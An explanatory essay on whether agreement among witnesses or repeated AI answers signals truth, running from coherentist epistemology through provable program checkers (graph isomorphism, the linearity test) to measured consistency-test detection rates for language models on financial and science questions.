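Philosophers have similarly asked whether agreement among witnesses can make a story credible when none of them is very credible alone. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may support the story only slightly, but there are so many possible false stories that liars would be unlikely to pick the same one. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Lewis wrote that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely".

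*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (Roche, 2010) considers a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. One witness who names Smith raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 30%. If the witnesses are independent, two who name him raise it to 62%, three to 86% and four to 96%, even though each witness is usually wrong.

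Lewis attached two conditions. The witnesses must be independent, because agreement among unreliable witnesses does not make their reports more likely to be true if they met beforehand and "fudged their stories into agreement" (quoted in Olsson 2002, *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*). Each report must also have some credibility of its own. Lewis observed that a novel can be detailed and coherent without giving anyone a reason to believe it.

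Laurence BonJour accepted the first condition and rejected the second in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He was then defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together and need no independently justified foundation. He argued that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He thought that if enough independent witnesses agree, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth, even if all are known to be habitual liars.

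Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, proved that this fails on the standard probabilistic reading. Let A be the claim and E₁ and E₂ two reports that A is true. Independence here means that once the truth about A is fixed, one report makes the other no more or less likely. Bayes' rule then gives:

p(A | E₁, E₂) / p(not A | E₁, E₂) = [p(E₁ | A) / p(E₁ | not A)] × [p(E₂ | A) / p(E₂ | not A)] × [p(A) / p(not A)]

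A report with no credibility leaves the probability of A unchanged, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying the ratios of any number of such reports still gives 1. With ten suspects, a witness without credibility names the culprit 10% of the time, no better than chance. If twenty such witnesses all named Smith, the probability of his guilt would still be 10%.

This is hard to believe at first. Roche repeats an explanation from Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji, which is that people tend to picture a witness who is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar. With ten suspects, that witness names the culprit half the time, which is far better than chance. One such report raises the probability of Smith's guilt to 50%, and two raise it to 90%. A witness with no credibility must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, because a liar has nine wrong names to choose from. Roche uses the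 same point to defend BonJour. He argues that coherentism needs coherence to support truth only when people don't know how reliable the sources are, not when the sources are probably unreliable. In a later paper, *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, he adds that coherentists reject foundations for justification but don't have to reject individual credibility.

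Answers to related questions resemble the testimony of several witnesses. A language model that is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions easily meets the credibility condition, so BonJour's disagreement with Lewis matters little in practice. The independence condition is harder to meet, because all the answers come from one model with one set of training data. Olsson cites Alvin Goldman's result that a witness who only copies another adds nothing, and notes that partial dependence weakens the effect of agreement without removing it. The share s in the ceiling model measures one form of this dependence, since systematic errors make the answers agree with each other while being wrong.

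Lewis's argument is also weaker for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one false answer, so two wrong answers always agree. With ten possible answers, two independent wrong guesses agree only one time in nine.

### The impossibility results

Two proofs show that, other things being equal, a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent and somewhat credible, as Lewis required.

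Both proofs treat coherence as more than the absence of contradiction. "John was at the crime scene", "John owns the type of gun the robber used" and "John deposited a large sum the next day" cohere strongly because each makes the others more probable, though none implies another. Philosophers have tried to measure this support. One measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. Shogenji's measure divides the same probability by the product of the statements' individual probabilities, so it gives a higher score to two witnesses who both name John than to two who both say "John, Paul or Mary". The proofs therefore apply to graded coherence scores and don't change the arithmetic of passing a hard rule.

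*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) compares two sets of three statements. For each set, three independent, equally reliable sources each report one statement. The table gives the probabilities before and after the reports. A source with a reliability of 0.9 is ten times as likely to report a statement if it is true as if it is false, and a source with a reliability of 0.5 is twice as likely.

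| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All three statements true, before any report | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, after reports with reliability 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| All true, after reports with reliability 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

At a reliability of 0.9, each false statement makes the reports ten times less likely. Two false statements are so improbable that the main risk is a single one, which is more common in the first set. At a reliability of 0.5, two false statements are a serious possibility, and the second set does worse because it has so many cases with two.

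Any coherence measure that depends only on the probabilities of the statements and ranks all sets must either rank one of these two sets higher or score them equally. If it ranks the first set higher, that set is less likely to be true than the second when the sources are reliable. If it ranks the second set higher, that set is less likely to be true than the first when the sources are unreliable. If it scores them equally, coherence cannot explain why one set is more likely to be true than the other at either level of reliability.

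Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. It varies how probable the claim is beforehand and treats the witnesses' reliability as uncertain. In a similar example, two witnesses each either know the culprit or pick a suspect at random. If each has a 50% chance of knowing and they agree, they are right with 90% probability when there are two suspects and 93% when there are ten. If each has only a 20% chance of knowing, the figures are 69% and 58%. Agreement is more striking with ten suspects than with two, but whether it is also more likely to be correct depends on how likely each witness is to know the culprit. Olsson concludes that no measure can both distinguish between such cases and always give the higher score to the more probable one. Someone testing a model therefore can't use a coherence score calculated from the answers alone in place of an estimate of how reliable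 those answers are.

### How defenders of coherence reply

Defenders mostly attack the assumptions. Bovens and Hartmann themselves think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked. A set of symptoms that all indicate the same disease may clearly fit together better than another set, but some pairs of sets may have no meaningful order. Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, describe several ways to resist both results. One option in the wider debate is to hold more things equal when comparing two sets. Olsson objects in the Stanford entry that holding enough things equal makes coherence favour truth by definition.

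Huemer had argued that three conditions (independence, no individual credibility, and support from agreement) conflict, and that this refutes coherentism. He later came to doubt that argument, as he explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011). *Weak bayesian coherentism* (Huemer 2007) derives a condition under which two sources without individual credibility can support a claim by agreeing. The 2011 paper replaces the usual definitions of independence and "no credibility", and shows that the new conditions are compatible with support from agreement. On the usual definition, a report has no credibility if it leaves the claim's probability unchanged when nobody has yet heard from the second witness. Huemer instead requires no change when the second witness fails to back the report up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, compatibility doesn't show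 that agreement must provide support, and the usual definition of independence has proved useful in many other fields.

*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that the result about witnesses without credibility doesn't apply when they also agree on incidental details. For example, two witnesses might both name Smith and both mention, unprompted, that the robber had a limp. The equation above treats each report only as a statement that A is true, so it leaves out whatever their agreement about the limp reveals about how they got their stories.

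A more modest defence is that higher coherence usually goes with higher probability, though not always. The Stanford entry describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which this held for almost all the established measures. A coherence score could then be a useful guide that sometimes misleads. But the sources still need to be independent, and that is the condition repeated answers from one model are most likely to fail.

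### When unanimity lowers confidence

In the ceiling model, further passes may be useless but can never do harm. But Gunn and colleagues describe situations in which further unanimous evidence makes a claim less probable. One is the identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a line of people.

They assume a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty and use error rates based on an experiment with mock crimes. In a properly run parade, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the parade is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased parade every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. The probability of guilt after k witnesses have all picked the suspect is then:

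p(guilty | k picks) = (0.99 × 0.52ᵏ + 0.01 × 0.9ᵏ) / (0.99 × 0.52ᵏ + 0.99 × 0.13ᵏ + 0.02 × 0.9ᵏ)

One witness raises the probability of guilt to 79%, and three raise it to 94%. It then falls to 88% with five witnesses and 59% with ten, without ever reaching 95%. Ten witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect only 0.14% of the time in a properly run parade, but they would all pick the suspect 35% of the time in a biased one. Ten identifications in a row are about 240 times as likely under bias, so bias is the more likely explanation even though it is rare. Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in the Talmud, under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant whom all of them found guilty.

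The decline requires a fault that produces agreement more reliably than the truth does. Here, witnesses in a biased parade pick the suspect 90% of the time, while witnesses in a fair parade pick a guilty suspect only 52% of the time. The fault must also make the evidence worthless. Gunn and colleagues note that if witnesses in a biased parade still picked guilty suspects slightly more often than innocent ones, the probability of guilt would fall but eventually rise again. The ceiling model lacks the first feature because a correct set of answers always passes a hard rule, and a systematic error can't pass more often than that.

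When tests use soft rules, which right answers sometimes break, many passes can lower the belief that an answer is right. Suppose right answers fail each test 5% of the time, independently, while systematic errors always pass. Suppose also that systematic errors make up 60% of wrong answers (s = 0.6), each test catches other errors half the time (d = 0.5), and the starting belief is 90%. Three passes then raise the belief to 92.2%, but ten bring it back to 90% and twenty lower it to 84%, because a right answer has only a 36% chance of passing all twenty tests, compared with 60% for a wrong one.

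Many passes could add little evidence if a negation test allows almost no rounding. A forecaster with real but slightly noisy estimates would occasionally fail such a test, while a model that answers 0.5 to everything would never fail. If a model passes a hundred of these tests, the tester should check whether its forecasts vary at all from one question to another.

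## Tests for which passing is a proven guarantee

In the ceiling model, passes lose their value because some errors are too consistent with one another for any test to catch, and only an answer key can show how common those errors are. For a few kinds of question, though, computer scientists have proved an upper limit on the miss rate that applies to every possible wrong program, even one written by somebody who knows the test and wants to defeat it. The tester therefore doesn't need to know which mistakes the program tends to make.

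### Checking one answer at a time

No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program does the job it is meant to do. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, proposed a more modest aim, which is to check the program's answer to one particular question when somebody needs it. The checker is itself a program, and it can put further questions to the program under examination. It has to meet two requirements:

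- If the program is right on every possible question, the checker probably accepts its answer.
- If the program's answer to the present question is wrong, the checker probably rejects it.

"Probably" can mean a probability as low as two-thirds, because the tester can repeat the check until the chance of a mistake is as small as they like.

Neither requirement covers a program that answers the present question correctly but makes mistakes on others. The checker relies on the program's replies to those other questions, so it may reject the correct answer. The detection rate d therefore has a proven minimum, but the false-alarm rate f could be anything. This can produce the reversed case described earlier, in which a pass is strong evidence that the answer is right and a failure shows only that the program has a fault somewhere.

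### Two graphs and a coin

The best-known checker deals with graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. For example, a graph whose lines form a single ring of six points is not isomorphic to one whose lines form two separate rings of three, even though both have six points and six lines, and two lines meet at every point. Deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic can be much harder when they have thousands of points, and when Blum and Kannan wrote, nobody knew a method that was sure to do it quickly.

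Suppose a program answers that two graphs, A and B, are not isomorphic. The tester then does the following:

1. Toss a fair coin in secret, and take A for heads or B for tails.
2. Relabel the points of that graph at random. Call the result H.
3. Ask the program whether A and H are isomorphic.
4. Count a pass if the program answers "yes" after heads or "no" after tails.

If A and B really differ, H is isomorphic to A only after heads, so a program that is always right passes every round.

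Now suppose that A and B are isomorphic after all, so that the program's original answer was wrong. Every relabelling of A is then also a relabelling of B, and the shuffle is equally likely to produce it from either graph. If both are single rings of six, for example, there are 60 different ways to label the ring, and H is equally likely to be any of the 60 whichever way the coin fell. H therefore contains no information about the coin. Whatever the program answers, it matches the coin with a probability of one half. Over k rounds:

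miss rate = (1/2)ᵏ

After 20 rounds the miss rate is 1 in 1,048,576. The formula is the same as for the independent tests in the previous section, where independence was an assumption about the model's errors. Here the tester makes the rounds independent by tossing a new coin each time. Even if mistakes elsewhere made the program fail the 20-round test half the time when its original answer was right, passing all 20 rounds would still multiply the odds that the answer is right by more than 500,000.

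A different method works if the program answers that A and B are isomorphic. The tester attaches a distinctive marker, such as a cluster of extra points, to one point of A. The tester then attaches the same marker to each point of B in turn, asking the program each time whether the two marked graphs are isomorphic. When the program answers "yes", the tester pairs the two marked points and moves on to the next point of A with a new marker. Once every point is paired, the tester has a complete relabelling and can check line by line, without the program's help, that it turns A into B. If it does, the program's original answer is certainly right.

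For the coin method's guarantee to hold, the coin must be fair, the shuffle must make every relabelling equally likely, and the program must have no way to find out how the coin fell. A program that can read the stored result from the tester's memory could pass every round with a wrong answer. A shuffle that always leaves the first point in place might also reveal how the coin fell. A memory fault in the checker would limit the guarantee too, as it did for the test of prime numbers.

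The guarantee holds whatever else is true of the program, even if it has unlimited computing power, it remembers all the earlier rounds, and its author knows the whole procedure. Unlike Lewis's witnesses, the program gains nothing by preparing its story, because the coin toss comes afterward.

### The linearity test

A checker examines one answer, but Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test, usually called the BLR test, that can show whether a program follows a certain kind of rule on nearly all its inputs.

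The inputs are strings of n bits, each 0 or 1. To add two strings, add them position by position with the convention that 1 + 1 = 0, so that 1100 + 1010 = 0110. A function f that returns a single bit is linear if, for all strings x and y:

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) explains that this is equivalent to f returning 1 if the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd and 0 if it is even. Linear functions of this kind are therefore also called parity functions. Computers use them to detect errors in stored or transmitted data.

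In each trial, the tester picks x and y at random, asks the program for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and checks whether the first two add up to the third. If the tester knows that the correct function is linear, a failed check proves that at least one of the three answers is wrong.

What a pass shows depends on how often a program that isn't linear breaks the rule. Define a program's distance as the share of inputs on which it differs from the linear function nearest to it. For bit strings, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, proved that:

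probability of failing a trial ≥ distance

Suppose a program passes 300 trials. If it differed from every linear function on 1% or more of inputs, each trial would have at least a 1% chance of failing, and the program would pass all 300 with a probability of at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the program agrees with a single linear function on more than 99% of inputs. The rule of three gives the same 1% limit for the rate of contradictions, but the theorem extends it to departures from a linear function, without the tester having to know a detection rate. The limit also doesn't depend on n, so 300 trials are enough even for 64-bit strings, which have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values.

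A stronger theorem gives a tighter limit on the distance from the same number of clean trials. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's original analysis, which covers many kinds of input besides bit strings, guaranteed only that the failure rate is at least two-ninths of the distance, so 300 clean trials would have limited the distance to 4.5%. Bellare and colleagues quote an earlier bound that is stronger for small distances. It guarantees a failure rate of nearly three times the distance, because each trial uses three answers and a single exception among them breaks the rule. Combined with their own theorem, it lowers the limit from 1% to about 0.33%.

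The proof is surprisingly short. For each linear function g, let c(g) be the share of inputs on which the program agrees with g, minus the share on which it disagrees. For the nearest linear function, c(g) is 1 − 2 × distance, and no other linear function has a higher value. Fourier analysis, which here means breaking the program's outputs down into linear functions, supplies two facts. The squares of all the c(g) add up to 1, and their cubes add up to the pass rate minus the failure rate. Each cube is c(g) times its square, so the sum of the cubes cannot exceed the largest c(g) times the sum of the squares:

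1 − 2 × failure rate = Σ c(g)³ ≤ largest c(g) × Σ c(g)² = 1 − 2 × distance

The failure rate is therefore at least as high as the distance. Because the squares add up to 1, a program cannot closely resemble many linear functions at once, so it cannot pass most trials by resembling each of them a little.

### The wrong linear function

The theorem shows that the program is close to some linear function, which may not be the correct one. Suppose the correct function adds up the bits in positions 1, 2 and 3, while the program adds up those in positions 1, 2 and 4. The program is linear, so it will pass any number of trials, but it is wrong whenever bits 3 and 4 differ, which is on half of all inputs. There are 2ⁿ linear functions on strings of n bits, and *Analysis of Boolean Functions* points out that the test does not reveal which one the program is close to.

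Any wrong linear function disagrees with the right one on exactly half of the inputs. This is because the difference between two linear functions is itself linear, and a linear function that isn't always 0 returns 1 on exactly half of the inputs. If the program is within 1% of some linear function after 300 clean trials, then it is either close to the right function and wrong on at most 1% of inputs, or close to another one and wrong on at least 49%.

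A few known answers can tell these apart. Suppose the tester knows the correct answers for 20 randomly chosen strings, and the program gets them all right. A program that is wrong at least 49% of the time would do this with a probability of at most 0.51²⁰, about 1.4 in a million. The known answers therefore rule out error rates of 49% or more, and the linearity test rules out those between 1% and 49%. Without the linearity test, the same 20 answers would show only, with 95% confidence, that the program's error rate is below 14%.

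### Anchors and self-correction

A tester may not know the answers for random strings. More often, the known answers are to easy questions. These questions can serve as anchors, which are questions that have independently known answers and are logically connected to the ones under test.

*Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz, 2016) shows that the values of a linear function on the n strings that contain a single 1 determine all its other values, so these strings are convenient anchors. For example, 1100 = 1000 + 0100, so f(1100) = f(1000) + f(0100). For 64-bit strings, the values at 64 anchors determine which of the 2⁶⁴ linear functions f is.

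Just asking the program for its answers at the anchors isn't safe. A program could store the 64 correct answers as special cases and compute the wrong linear function everywhere else. It would pass the check at the anchors, and the linearity test would almost certainly miss the special cases, because they make up only 64 of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs.

The solution is a technique called self-correction. To find the value at a string x, the tester picks a random string y, asks the program for f(y) and f(x + y) rather than f(x), and adds the two answers. For a linear function the sum is f(x), because y cancels out (y + y is a string of zeros). The strings y and x + y are each random on their own, so if the program departs from its nearest linear function on at most 1% of inputs, each answer has at most a 1% chance of being an exception. The sum is then the linear function's value at x with probability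 at least 98%. The tester can repeat this with 11 different choices of y and take the majority result, which is wrong less than 3 times in 100 million.

If the program stores the correct anchor answers as special cases, self-correction avoids them and reveals the function the program computes everywhere else. A wrong linear function differs from the right one on at least one of the 64 anchors, so the tester will almost certainly find the mismatch. If the corrected values match all 64 known answers, the program's nearest linear function is the right one. The tester can then use the same majority method to answer any question correctly, including the few that the program gets wrong when asked directly.

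With 1,400 linearity trials instead of 300, a program with a distance of 1% or more has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing. These trials take 4,200 questions, and correcting the 64 anchors takes another 1,408. About 5,600 questions and 64 known answers are therefore enough to establish, with near certainty, how to get a right answer for all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs.

The 1% limit applies to strings chosen uniformly at random, but the questions people ask may be mostly among the exceptions. Self-correction avoids this problem for linear functions. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) studies the harder problem of testing linearity when some inputs are more likely than others, because each bit is 1 with a fixed probability that need not be one half. The ordinary test doesn't fit this setting. If the bits of x and y are each 1 with a probability of 10%, the bits of x + y are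 1 with a probability of 18%, so the third question comes from a different distribution.

### Which AI answers meet the conditions

Both tests use random questions that don't reveal their role in the test. In the graph test, if the program is wrong, H looks the same whichever way the coin fell. In the linearity test, a program cannot distinguish x + y from a fresh random string. Testers of language models can do something similar when they can shuffle a feature completely, such as the labels of a graph or the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. This is much harder with ordinary language. Suppose a model answers that two clauses in a contract have different legal effects. The tester could toss a coin to choose one of the clauses, reword it and ask the model which clause it came from. If the clauses have the same effect, the model should have to guess. But a reworded clause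 usually keeps a few words or the sentence structure of its original, and a model can pass by recognising them. A negated question is even easier to recognise because it usually contains the word "not".

The linearity theorem also assumes that the program answers each question without reference to the others. A program that receives x, y and x + y together can pass every trial without computing anything useful, by choosing the first two answers at random and giving their sum as the third. A language model that answers related questions in one chat can similarly make its later answers fit its earlier ones. Asking each question in a separate chat meets the condition, as long as the model keeps no memory between chats.

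Most AI answers fall furthest short in their structure. In the earlier example, ten unrelated yes-or-no questions and their negations had 1,024 coherent sets of answers. Two of those sets can differ on a single fact, so a model with one misconception passes every negation test. There are also 1,024 linear functions on ten-bit strings, but any two of them differ on 512 of the 1,024 inputs, so a perfectly coherent program cannot be wrong on just one input. Polynomials have a similar property, since two different polynomials of degree 3 agree on at most three inputs. Computer scientists have used this property to build checkers for much harder problems, including whether a complicated logical formula is true, but facts about history or medicine have no such structure.

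Even when a test's questions are tightly connected, passing it may not guarantee that most of the answers are right. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) stresses that for linear functions "a global violation necessarily implies lots of local violations", so a program that is far from every linear function must break the linearity test's rule in many places. This isn't true of chess, for instance. Suppose both players make only perfect moves, and White is winning in all 200 positions of the game, the last of which is checkmate. Each position must have the same value as the next, and anyone can see the result of the last one. A program that follows this rule at every step and gets the last position right must be right about all 200. But a program that calls the first 100 positions drawn and the last 100 won breaks the rule at only one of the 199 steps, although half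 its answers are wrong. A tester who checks 20 of the steps at random will miss the break 90% of the time.

Anchors are plentiful for factual questions, but each one constrains few other answers. A model's correct answer about the capital of France doesn't logically constrain its answer about the side effects of a drug. For forecasts, the anchors are mostly past events, which usually only limit the range of possible answers. In the Mount Everest example, the count for 2025 is only a minimum for 2035, so a forecast above it can still be far too high. The graph test avoids this problem because the tester creates a question with a known answer by shuffling one of the graphs. A tester can do the same for other problems that are easier to set than to solve, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors of the product.

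Code can meet all the conditions more easily than any other AI output. Suppose a language model writes a program that calculates a parity bit for an error-correcting code. The theorem holds no matter who or what wrote the program, so the tester can apply the linearity test to the program rather than to the model. The tester can run the program separately for each question, so that it stores nothing between them, and compare the corrected values with known ones.

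Much other code follows no such rule, so testers must measure the detection rate instead of proving it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, studied probabilistic programs, which describe the random process behind a set of data. Such a program can run without errors and still use a bell curve for data that contain far more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. When language models wrote these programs from scratch, 15 to 47% of those that ran were statistically wrong. Unit tests, which check individual pieces of code, caught none of them, so passing those tests was no evidence that the statistics were right.

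Xu and colleagues developed a check on calibration, meaning how well a program's probabilities match what happens. With a correct program to compare against, the check caught 88% of the faults in a benchmark, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Without one, it caught 62 to 78%. At the 88% rate, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is right by 0.98/0.12, or about 8, which would raise 70% confidence to 95%. However, the benchmark covers 14 types of fault, and there is no proof that the check would catch other types as often.

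## Experiments with answer keys: how often wrong answers pass

For most questions people ask language models, no theorem limits the miss rate, so testers have to measure it. They take questions with known answers, run the coherence test without using the answer key, and then check the model's answers against the key. Each answer is right or wrong and passes or fails, and the counts of these four combinations give the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f.

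### Financial exam questions

Zhang and colleagues published the counts for all four cells in 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets are multiple choice. Two of these come from different levels of the CFA exam for investment analysts, and one comes from the CMT exam for specialists in market charts. In the fourth set, FinQA, the model has to calculate a number from a company's financial tables.

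For each question, another language model wrote three variants of each of up to ten kinds. Shuffling the options, paraphrasing the question or translating it should not change the answer, but negating the question should. Other kinds add true background information or irrelevant text. Each observation consists of a model's answers to the original question and to three variants of one kind. It passes if its consistency score is at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

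| | Pass | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 19,579 | 1,577 | 21,156 |
| Answer wrong | 1,213 | 801 | 2,014 |
| Total | 20,792 | 2,378 | 23,170 |

The two rates follow directly:

d = 801 / 2,014 ≈ 0.40

f = 1,577 / 21,156 ≈ 0.07

The test therefore misses 60% of the wrong answers. Overall, 91.3% of the answers were right, compared with 94.2% of those that passed and 66.3% of those that failed. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.5, and a failure multiplies the odds that it is wrong by about 5.3.

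A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass here, but a flagged answer is still twice as likely to be right as wrong. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than ten to one at the start, and a failure reduces that ratio only by a factor of 5.3. Discarding every flagged answer would remove 1,577 right answers along with 801 wrong ones, and would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

These rates are less certain than 23,170 observations would suggest, because the observations are not independent. They come from only 800 questions, or about 29 observations per question. If both models make the same mistake on one question, that question can add dozens of observations to the same cell.

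### What the consistency score can and cannot show

For multiple-choice questions, Zhang and colleagues calculate the consistency score from the entropy H of the n answers, a standard measure of how spread out they are:

score = 1 − H / log n

The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ. If three of four answers agree, it is 0.59, so four multiple-choice answers score 0.8 or higher only if they all agree. This affects how to read two of the paper's findings.

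Requiring complete agreement among answers catches more errors than accepting a split, but it still misses more than half of them. As the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1, the detection rate rises from about 0.17 to about 0.42, and coherent wrong answers fall from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations. Four multiple-choice answers cannot score between 0.59 and 1, so raising the threshold within that range could not have changed the results.

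The paper also reports that in 77.7% of the coherent wrong observations, the model gave the identical wrong answer every time, and it treats this as its main evidence that the errors are stable. That is 942 of the 1,213 observations, which is exactly the number that came from the three multiple-choice sets. The other 271 came from FinQA. The most likely explanation is that every multiple-choice observation that passed had identical answers, as the score requires, and that the check for identical answers never matched FinQA's free-form numbers. If so, the 77.7% is just the share of these errors that came from multiple-choice questions and is not separate evidence that the errors are stable, though they may well be.

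The detection rate also varied widely between the question sets:

| Question set | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that passed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 52% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 42% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 40% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 17% |

The models were wrong on roughly 8 to 9% of the observations in every set, yet the same procedure caught three times the share of errors on CFA Level 1 as on FinQA. A tester could not have predicted this gap from the models' accuracy. Part of it may come from the scoring. If none of the 271 passing FinQA observations had identical answers, the scoring for free-form numbers must have allowed some differences that the multiple-choice scoring would have penalised.

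### Fifty answers to the same question

Repeated sampling is easier to run because nobody has to write variants. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well it works on hard questions. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants put questions to three sizes of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and drew 50 answers to each question, for a total of 265,000. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

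The tested answer is the most common of the 50, and it passes if at least 80% of the samples agree with it. On GPQA, passing answers from the full-size GPT-4.1 were wrong 48% of the time. Passing answers from GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, were wrong only 28% of the time when the prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought).

Those two percentages don't show how much the test contributed, because the models also differed in overall accuracy. Ding's other figures let us separate the test's contribution from the models' accuracy. GPT-4.1 passed on 77% of the GPQA questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong, so wrong answers that passed made up 0.77 × 0.48, or 37%, of all its answers. Since 52% of all its answers were wrong, 0.37/0.52, or 71%, of the wrong answers passed, and d is 0.29. The same calculation gives the other rates below, which are approximate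 because the published percentages are rounded.

| Model on GPQA | Right before the test | d | f | Right after a pass | Right after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 0.52 | 0.31 | 61% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 58% | 0.61 | 0.27 | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 52% | 35% |

For the full-size GPT-4.1, a pass raised the chance of being right by only four percentage points. The model was slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1 mini but much more likely to repeat its answers, so agreement between them was weaker evidence that they were correct. Ding suggests that training after the initial stage may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, but did not test this explanation.

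A pass multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by between 1.2 and 1.9 in these four cases, and by 1.5 on the financial questions. The effect of a failure varied more, multiplying the odds that an answer was wrong by anywhere from 1.6 for GPT-4.1 nano to 5.3 on the financial questions. Most of that difference comes from false alarms, or right answers that failed. On GPQA the models were often close to guessing, so even their right answers were unstable and frequently failed.

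Ding also ran a smaller trial with newer models, asking three Claude models 48 GPQA questions ten times each. The reported percentages imply that Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 42 questions and was right on 27 of those. Five of the six answers that failed were wrong. The rates are rough with so few questions, but as in the financial results, a failure is a serious warning that an answer is wrong, while a pass adds little assurance that it is right.

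The GPT-4.1 experiment has its own weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which version of the model they used. When Ding repeated part of it with a recorded version, GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than mini's, at the same accuracy. A few GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the key. If the key is wrong, a model that keeps giving the correct answer counts as coherent and wrong, which makes the test look worse than it is.

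### What repeated samples measure

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data to find out why wrong answers agree so often. They started from the idea that a model may have a fixed preference on each question, such as choosing option B 90% of the time. They estimated these preferences from some runs, simulated independent draws from the estimates, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in runs whose most common answer was wrong.

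The fixed preferences reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78% on AIME. For five models with publicly available weights, which the team sampled with a single prompt, the preferences reproduced nearly all of it on both sets. The rest of the agreement in Ding's data may come from the participants' different prompts, which might lead a model towards different wrong answers. Because the procedure and the type of model changed together, the study doesn't show which one made the difference.

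If this account is right, more samples from the same prompt mainly give a more precise measure of the model's preference. If a model chooses a particular wrong option 90% of the time, fifty samples will reach 80% agreement about 99% of the time, and five hundred samples will almost always do so. If it chooses that option only 60% of the time, fifty samples will reach 80% agreement less than 1% of the time. These figures would be the same if the option were right. Repeated sampling separates strong preferences from weak ones, so it helps identify correct answers only to the extent that the model's strong preferences are more often correct.

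Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and checked whether the most common answer still had the same content. It did for 56% of the questions with GPT-4.1 and only 35% with mini. Both models also chose the last option, D, only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there. Some of the agreement in the original runs therefore came from the position of an answer rather than its content, and repeating the questions with the options in the same order could not have revealed this.

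### Errors that survive every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which a model repeats the same mistake every time. They took one answer at temperature zero, where the model always picks the word it rates most probable, and 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 others had the same meaning, they classified it as a self-consistent error. A separate program counted two answers as having the same meaning if each implied the other.

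They applied this definition to nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as common as in smaller models or slightly more common.

If that trend is general, a coherence test can lose power as a model improves. For example, if a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 answers, and a larger one makes 10 of each, accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the share of errors that repetition could catch falls from 75% to 50%. The ceiling 1/s, which is the most that any number of passes can multiply the odds that an answer is correct, falls from 4 to 2. The comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini points the same way, although the larger model was not more accurate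 in that case.

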